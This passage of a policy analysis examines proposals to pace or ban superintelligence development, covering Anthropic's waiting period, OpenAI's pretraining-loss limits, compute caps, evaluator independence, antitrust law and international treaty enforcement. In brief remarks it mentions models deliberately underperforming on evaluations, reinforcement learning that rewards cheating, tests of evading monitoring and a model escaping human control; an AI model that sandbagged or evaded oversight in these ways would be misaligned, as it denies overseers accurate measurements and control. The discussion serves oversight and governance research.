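The 0.7% figure includes deaths but not illness, poverty or anything else that superintelligence might relieve. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who proposes a delay has to accept that it could cause other families similar losses.

However, researchers could keep using existing AI models to look for drugs while superintelligence is delayed, and any success would reduce what people lose by waiting longer. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. They would then lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten. He doubts that AI short of AGI will lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then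 reach billions of people.

A temporary delay might also become permanent. On Bostrom's assumptions, a 1% chance of that is a greater expected loss to people now alive than a full year of ordinary deaths, since they would lose nearly all of their 1,400 years. A permanent delay would also trouble someone who cares about future generations. *Astronomical Waste* counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies early. A pause is less likely to become permanent if whoever imposes it says in advance what would end it, as OpenAI did in September.

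## How could the pace of development be limited, and who would check?

Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Rival companies can pace development together only if they agree on what to limit and trust someone to check it. OpenAI decided for itself when to end its pauses, and its competitors had to take its word that it had stopped. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a proposal for pacing, with Anthropic's stronger on checking and OpenAI's stronger on measurement.

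### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-level access to its systems and processes. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen in that order, and Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

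In November Amodei added five principles for American legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains what they would require of companies at or near the frontier:

1. Risk assessments whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents.
2. Mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
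3. Embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Capability thresholds that a company can't pass without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei leaves the hardest details open, including what counts as "significantly more capable" and who would license the testers. The fifth principle also requires comparing gains in capability with gains in safety, and nobody has a common unit for the two.

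The waiting period for new models is the most specific part of Amodei's plan. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). During that time, the company can still use a new model for safety and security work. This exemption is sensible but hard to police, because a better way to keep agents on task makes them both safer and more useful for research.

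If a company waits before using a new model for research, the wait delays the next model by less than the length of the wait, because research continues with the old model. If the new model would take 200 days to produce its successor and the old model would take 400, the old model does 3.5% of the work during a 14-day wait. The new model then needs 193 days to finish, for a total of 207. The 14-day wait therefore delays the successor by seven days, and a 90-day wait would delay it by 45.

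Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that recursive self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. The six waits would total 84 days, and the true delay would be shorter because the old model could keep working during each wait. But a fixed wait slows development proportionally more as progress speeds up. If the old model needed 40 days to produce a successor and the new one only 20, the wait would add seven days, about a third of the 20 days it would otherwise take. This gives some support to Amodei's claim that even a short wait helps to stop self-improvement from running out of control. Amodei also says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

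Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general release of new frontier models. Parekh reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional technical staff, including senior capability researchers, to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay. He calls the voluntary measures experiments, so Anthropic remains free to drop them.

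### OpenAI's limit relative to people

OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, the same day as Anthropic's announcement. In it, Altman and Brockman call for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reason for a limit, which is that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned. If they are right, solving alignment would not remove the need for a limit. Amodei, by contrast, mainly wants time to make AI safe.

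The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people themselves became more capable. The first condition would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the limits would start, who would check them or what the penalty would be for breaking them. OpenAI had earlier called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the new proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes its present legal and practical force, because the proposal doesn't include a number that developers would have to stay under. However, OpenAI has published data that could help others choose one.

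### The case for pretraining loss

OpenAI's preferred measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in AI comes mostly from training better compressors. Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, because a computer can store a token in about −log₂ p bits if a model gives it probability p. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.90, or a perplexity of 2.5 and about 1.3 bits per token. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities, though he doesn't know which, at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or about one bit per token.

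The best argument for using loss is that developers could use it to tell when a model is likely to have abilities that nobody is testing for. A test of hacking measures only hacking, and someone has to think of the test first. Loss also reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers stop at an agreed level until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

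OpenAI released the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate and 15 months at the new one. The test data come from OpenAI's own codebase, so the trend may differ for other kinds of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small.

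Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total penalty of 1,170. One company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, which gives an average loss of 0.90. The other divides it into 1,800 and gets 0.65. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop the second company but not the first. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic does use more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead would largely fix the problem, and OpenAI staff replied that this would not be difficult. The companies would still need a common test set that none of them had trained on.

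A model's loss also doesn't show whether it has reached human-level ability. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even a small version of GPT-3 predicted text better than people, but this did not make it superintelligent. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI "relative to people", so someone would have to establish separately which abilities a model has at a given loss.

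### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls Pachocki's article valuable and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The main one is that it does not account for reinforcement learning.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's examples. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

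| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss can indicate the least a model can do, but not the most. Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's data supports this. He finds that pretraining performance hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the gains came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

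A cap on loss could therefore change how companies train without slowing them much. For example, a developer might spend 60 units of computing power on pretraining and 40 on reinforcement learning, then double its budget after reaching the cap. If it put all the new computing power into reinforcement learning, that stage's share of the total would rise from 40% to 70%. The developer might even start with a smaller pretrained model and train it more afterwards.

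That could make misalignment worse, because training of this kind can reinforce cheating, as it did before the Hugging Face attack. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) also notes Anthropic's concern that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train. They would then have those methods ready when the limit rose.

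Kaplan's remaining objection is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse with almost no effect on what the model can do. For example, the developer could have the model spread a tenth of its probability evenly over all possible tokens. Loss would rise by up to 0.105 (the value of −ln 0.9), so a model at 0.69 could appear to be at almost 0.80. The model would still rank the tokens in the same order, so it would be just as capable. An evaluator with access to the model could probably detect this, but an outsider who saw only the published loss could not.

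Davidmanheim thinks that most other plausible measures are even easier to manipulate than loss, which is a reasonable argument for using loss as one measure among several. A developer can hold down a benchmark score by leaving out some training and adding it later, and a capable model might underperform on purpose. Kaplan would supplement loss with a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would be harder to manipulate, but companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

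### Limits on computing power and AI's share of research

Computing power is the easiest quantity for an outsider to count. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (adjustable weight) per token, so a model with a trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would take about 96 days. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the length of the run could calculate an upper bound on the operations used without seeing the model.

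A fixed compute limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If their efficiency triples each year, the same limit allows 27 times as much effective compute after three years. To hold effective compute steady, regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. According to Faisal, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A limit at that level would not have stopped those models.

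A cap on a company's total computing power would work better than a cap on each training run, since it would also restrict the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers compute caps to limits on what models can do. He argues that capability limits let companies keep improving their algorithms, which a foreign power might steal and use at once. But a cap on total computing power could also restrict safety research and customer use unless the rules treated them separately, which would give companies a reason to relabel other work as one of these.

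A limit on AI's share of research would address recursive self-improvement most directly. In principle, if people have to do at least a tenth of all research labour, AI can increase total labour at most tenfold. If they have to do at least 1%, the maximum is a hundredfold. But this calculation requires a common unit of labour, and there is no obvious one. If someone approves a thousand AI-designed experiments in an afternoon, their contribution could be counted as a thousand decisions or as four hours' work.

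Anthropic has proposed tracking how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures would be useful as warnings even if they are too imprecise to base a legal limit on. The table compares the main options.

| Limit | What evaluators would check | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips and running time | Better algorithms |
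| Pretraining loss | Predictions on unseen text | More reinforcement learning |
| Finished model's capability | Benchmark results | Deliberate underperformance |
| AI's share of research | Records of human and AI work | Token human approval |
| Waiting period | Dates and access logs | Relabelling capability research as safety work |

Of the things that could be limited, training compute is the only one an outsider could estimate reasonably well from the hardware alone. Checking the others requires people inside the company, or records the company can't easily alter.

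### Laws and voluntary checks

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for outside checking, but it does not oblige anyone to allow it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the people who signed it with Trump on 29 September: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

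- Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same.
- An independent committee of the board that receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. It also sets no limit on capability or speed, so a company could comply fully while speeding up development.

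In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei, in response, called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A voluntary review can find problems, but a company that expects to fail can decline to take part.

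California, New York and the European Union have passed binding rules. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the most capable general-purpose models, and its July 2025 code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply.

| | Covers | Main duties | Maximum fine |
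|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and, under the code, usually arrange outside evaluation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

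These laws make companies disclose more, but none limits how fast they develop AI. Kaplan's disclosure also shows a weakness in the American thresholds. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, they appear to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, however capable they are. A developer that has trained one larger model still has company-wide duties, but the law would not require the same report for each smaller model it releases. The EU's lower threshold covers more models. Meta refused to sign the EU code and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but the Act still applies to both.

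### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates disliked that evaluators would not have needed a licence and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Critics considered it weaker than the main AI safety bill already before Congress.

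One argument for involving a court is that an official with unlimited power to block models could use it to punish a political opponent. But "imminent" is a difficult standard to apply to a new kind of danger. The evidence that a model could escape human control may be ambiguous until it escapes, and a government would have to persuade a judge before then.

Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei's November principles are considerably stronger. They include licensed testers with the power to block internal training. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that federal law should be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei also opposes letting companies escape liability merely by complying with federal law. The change may show that public criticism worked. The next text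 that Anthropic gives to Congress will be a better test, because a company can support stronger rules in an essay than in a bill it proposes.

### Can evaluators be independent?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's own staff. But bank supervisors have legal authority and the bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators in and could presumably withdraw the invitation. Even legal authority doesn't guarantee action. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its own supervisors had identified many of the bank's problems but had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them.

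Outside evaluators' access has improved. Anthropic plans to embed people from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Involving several organisations makes it harder for one evaluator sympathetic to the company to determine the conclusion. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed also went well beyond what an outsider could have learned from released models.

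Anthropic's redactions left readers unable to tell whether the evidence justified METR's conclusions. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Keeping details from rivals makes sense if the aim is to limit the pace of development, and a government agency or a second evaluator could still examine the full version without publishing it, as a court can with secret evidence.

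Whoever pays the evaluators may influence what they find. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though Anthropic's job offer to a METR team member shows that other conflicts can arise. The best evidence on payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, with a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI evaluation requires more judgement than a pollution reading, so bias might be harder to detect. The Accord requires an "independent" auditor but does not prevent the company from taking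 part in the choice.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that all three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the reason given was the way of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

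The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A company has to protect model weights, security flaws and customers' data, and an employee with good motives can still break a reasonable rule. But if the company alone decides which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, the remaining staff may keep quiet about the facts the evaluator needs, whether or not the dismissals were fair.

SB 53 protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to public authorities or certain colleagues, but not those who report them to a private evaluator such as METR. A law on embedded evaluators could extend the protection to these reports, and could specify which company secrets staff may share and how evaluators must protect them.

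### Antitrust law and the incumbents

An agreement to slow down may be illegal. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between competitors not to sell a better product looks much like one. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which it said would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

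Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would require government support. The Accord's regular meetings don't solve this legal problem. Companies can usually develop common safety tests together, but jointly agreeing to a ceiling on capability is legally riskier. A presidential signature does not stop a state or a customer from suing. Each company could adopt the same limit independently, which would be legally safer but easier to abandon.

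Congress could solve the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself or granting a narrow exemption. The Defense Production Act offers a precedent. It allows the president to approve certain voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, though it is uncertain whether an agreement to slow AI development would qualify. An exemption should cover only safety limits and the information needed to check them, since companies that meet to discuss when to release a model could easily discuss what to charge for it.

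Some critics suspect that the purpose of such limits is protection from competition. Amodei says opponents have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to suit itself. Nvidia's Huang rejected the September plan, according to Parekh, though a slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delays. This shows that caution need not frighten investors, but share prices move for many reasons, and the rise is weak evidence about motives.

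The charge is more convincing for some rules than for others. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and gives its rivals time to catch up, so Anthropic and OpenAI would lose part of their advantage. Fixed costs, by contrast, favor large companies. If evaluation cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. Applying the rules only near the frontier protects most small companies, but not a newcomer about to challenge the leaders.

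Congress could reduce this burden by charging each developer a levy in proportion to its computing power and using the money to pay evaluators assigned by a public body. Developers would then no longer choose their own evaluators. They could still lobby the public body, however, and the leading developers would still have the most money to do so.

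## Should superintelligence be prohibited, and could a ban be enforced?

A prohibition would stop developers from building superintelligence, rather than only limit their pace. Campaigners and lawmakers have proposed three kinds. A permanent ban has no built-in end. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains one, along with a temporary pause in other advanced AI development, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A conditional ban lasts until certain conditions are met, such as scientists agreeing that the technology is safe. A ban on traits forbids particular abilities, such as resisting shutdown, or activities, such as recursive self-improvement.

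Permanent and conditional bans are less different than they sound, because Congress can repeal a permanent ban, and a conditional ban would last forever if nobody could meet its conditions. If a ban covers specific abilities, nobody can test a system for them until a developer has trained the system. That may be too late if the forbidden ability is escaping human control. The most detailed proposals therefore limit the computing power used in training.

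### Who would decide that the conditions hold?

The best-known proposal for a conditional ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". It has at least 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

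The signatories have little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among them, and calls the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

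Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that polling by the institute, which was campaigning for a ban, found that 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The other 31% backed neither. The poll predates the Hugging Face attack and the mathematical results of 2026, so opinion may have moved in either direction since. It also doesn't show how people would vote if a ban meant waiting longer for new medicines.

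No institution has the job of declaring a scientific consensus on superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest, but it summarises evidence for governments and does not certify systems. It is also unclear how much agreement would count as "broad". Suppose 90% of experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other 10% put it at 50%. Nine in ten would agree that the system was safe, yet the average estimate would be about 5%. Many of the best-informed experts also work for the developers or own shares in them.

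Testing whether the people making a declaration understand the argument for safety could make it more credible. Barrett and colleagues tried their method for such testing on the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on their fictional robotics company. They suggest that an inability to understand a highly advanced AI may itself be useful information. A panel that had to list what it could not explain would at least find it harder to present a guess as a consensus.

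The second condition has a similar gap, because the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree. If 60% of Americans approved, they would be about 2.5% of the world's population, and everyone else would face the same risk. A worldwide vote is hardly practical, so governments would probably decide on their citizens' behalf.

### A draft agreement between governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written the most complete plan for a ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an earlier draft treaty, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

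The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

Many existing models exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but developers could not train new ones with that much computing power. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

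To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered building that inspectors could visit. Countries would have 120 days to register their clusters. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group whose cluster was small enough to go unregistered would take a long time to break the main limit.

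The agreement would also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. It would leave alone most work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument has weakened since 2025 because AI agents can do a growing part of the work.

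Members would refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the agreement. If that failed, they could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt a project by other means. Such disruption would resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, but it would follow agreed rules, and members would first go through a procedure for settling disputes.

Scher and colleagues also say more than the *Statement on Superintelligence* about when a ban could end. Their suggested conditions include an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. The proposed agreement's governing council would at first include only the United States and China, and both would have to approve any change the council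 initiated. Either could therefore keep the ban in place, and other countries would have no vote unless the council admitted them.

### Aguirre's chip controls

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes AI that governments should prohibit from AI they should manage. The prohibition would mainly cover a runaway advance to superintelligence, and governments would regulate powerful general systems short of that. He suggests a training limit of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's, and a separate limit on how fast a model can run.

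Much of the enforcement would happen inside the chips. A chip could report its location, block connections to chips not on an approved list, or stop after a set amount of work until a regulator renewed its licence. *Keep the Future Human* also proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would receive usage reports directly from the hardware and could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

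Aguirre notes that many phones and some laptops already have similar security features, which have generally worked well. But while a phone's lock usually only has to stop a thief, these controls would have to withstand a government that owned the chips and could spend years taking them apart. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would use human inspectors, which is more intrusive but doesn't depend on unfinished technology.

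A limit of 10²⁷ would leave nearly all present AI development legal, so governments might find it easier to accept, but it would fail if a smaller training run could produce an uncontrollable system. MIRI's limit leaves a much larger safety margin but would stop much work that may be harmless.

### Better algorithms erode the limit

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute limit allows more effective compute. After three years, it allows 27 times as much if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or 216 times as much at the sixfold yearly rate that newer work suggests.

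The table shows how long it would be before permitted or undetected training could match a run of 10²⁶ operations that uses today's algorithms. The first row assumes, for illustration, that a research ban cuts the yearly gain to 20%.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in the allowance after three years | Until a 10²⁴ run matches today's 10²⁶ run | Until 16 H100s running for a year match it |
|---|---|---|---|
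| 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 25 years | 29 years |
| 3 times | 27 times | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 6 times | 216 times | 2.6 years | 3.0 years |

Lowering the limit would help only for a while. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the coalition would have to lower its limit from 10²⁴ operations to about 5 × 10²¹ within three years to keep effective compute constant. Sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in less than four days. The coalition would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters and finally ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

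A ban could therefore last for decades only if the limits on research worked. They might not have to work perfectly, because the historical rates of progress come from years when companies published many of their methods and had more chips for experiments each year. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. One discovery of that size would use up as much of the safety margin as almost two years of progress at the threefold rate, possibly without warning.

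Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which makes the problem more urgent. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power, and quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used considerably fewer. One reply notes that the disclosure doesn't cover every model, so the strongest may have needed more.

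This is a bigger problem for Aguirre's limit than for MIRI's. His cap on training is 10²⁷ operations, so it would have allowed any model that used fewer than 10²⁶. MIRI's limit would still have stopped every model that used more than 10²⁴. But if a frontier model takes less computing power than people had assumed, a secret project could build one with fewer chips.

### What inspectors could find, and what they would miss

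New chips would be the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered building. China's growing domestic industry makes this harder, but a new chip factory is not easy to hide.

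Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s from its size and power use, and can probably find one with 10,000. The researchers are unsure about sites with 1,000, and say those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. For smaller sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and tip-offs. These methods work only if the government wants to find the chips, so they would fail if it was hiding its own project.

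Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 3,200 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. The chips would draw perhaps 4 or 5 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory. A secret project large enough to match many of this year's frontier models could therefore fall in the range where detection is uncertain. The project would also need more chips for experiments, and skilled staff whose disappearance from ordinary jobs might attract attention. But if its algorithms became three times as efficient, the same training run would need only about 1,070 chips.

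Inspectors at a registered site would also have to find out what the chips were doing. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so restricting a site to slow cables would prevent large-scale training but still let it run finished models. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether the results matched.

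*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job their chips do and let auditors check the logs. Dean and Larsen think extra security measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That might be good enough for a slowdown, in which their example company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20%. It would be much less reassuring under a ban, because if the error were 6% of the total computing power of a company with a million H100s, 60,000 chips could be doing unauthorised work, enough for a 10²⁶ run in under three weeks.

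A newer difficulty is that people may be able to use existing models for the research a ban would forbid. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to control training, and wrote that in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much just by running. They warned that if that changed, governments would need more invasive checks on how people used models. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it has begun to change. An agreement signed today would have to prevent people from using permitted models for forbidden research, which can look very similar to permitted work from outside. For example, a request to make a program run faster could be ordinary engineering or part of a new training method.

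A country could also leave the agreement openly. With 100,000 registered chips, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, perhaps before other members had agreed on a response. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could lengthen that time to a decade or more, but people would also lose the use of today's AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on fast enforcement.

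### The case against a ban

Some critics accept that superintelligence is dangerous but still oppose a ban. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, supports an AI agency and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he says a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. Scher and colleagues' own figures support his objection to a unilateral ban. They estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A ban observed only by the United States and China might gain a couple of years before a developer elsewhere reached the same point.

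A ban would also reward anyone who broke it successfully, since the violator would have no competitors. If the chance of a successful violation were 2% a year, the chance over 20 years would be 33%, and the project that succeeded would probably be secretive and less careful than today's developers. Supporters can reply that the world would still have had years to work on alignment, and that racing could bring the same danger much sooner. Which side is right depends on whether researchers would use those years well, and a ban on AI research would have to leave enough alignment work legal to make that possible.

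How much a ban would harm useful AI depends on where governments set the limit. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* argues that AI tools could help solve pressing problems without superintelligence. MIRI's agreement would allow people to keep using existing models and developers to build many specialised ones. But it would prevent a new general model from improving on today's at medical research, and it might stop a company from retraining a faulty model to behave better if that took more than 10²³ operations. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions, and the harm would depend heavily on how quickly it did so. Any benefits delayed by a ban would also count as harm.

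Opponents also fear a surveillance state, since the agreement would register chips, inspect training data and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That argument holds only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a ban. Someone who thinks it is decades away, as Newport may, would be accepting surveillance now to guard against a distant danger.

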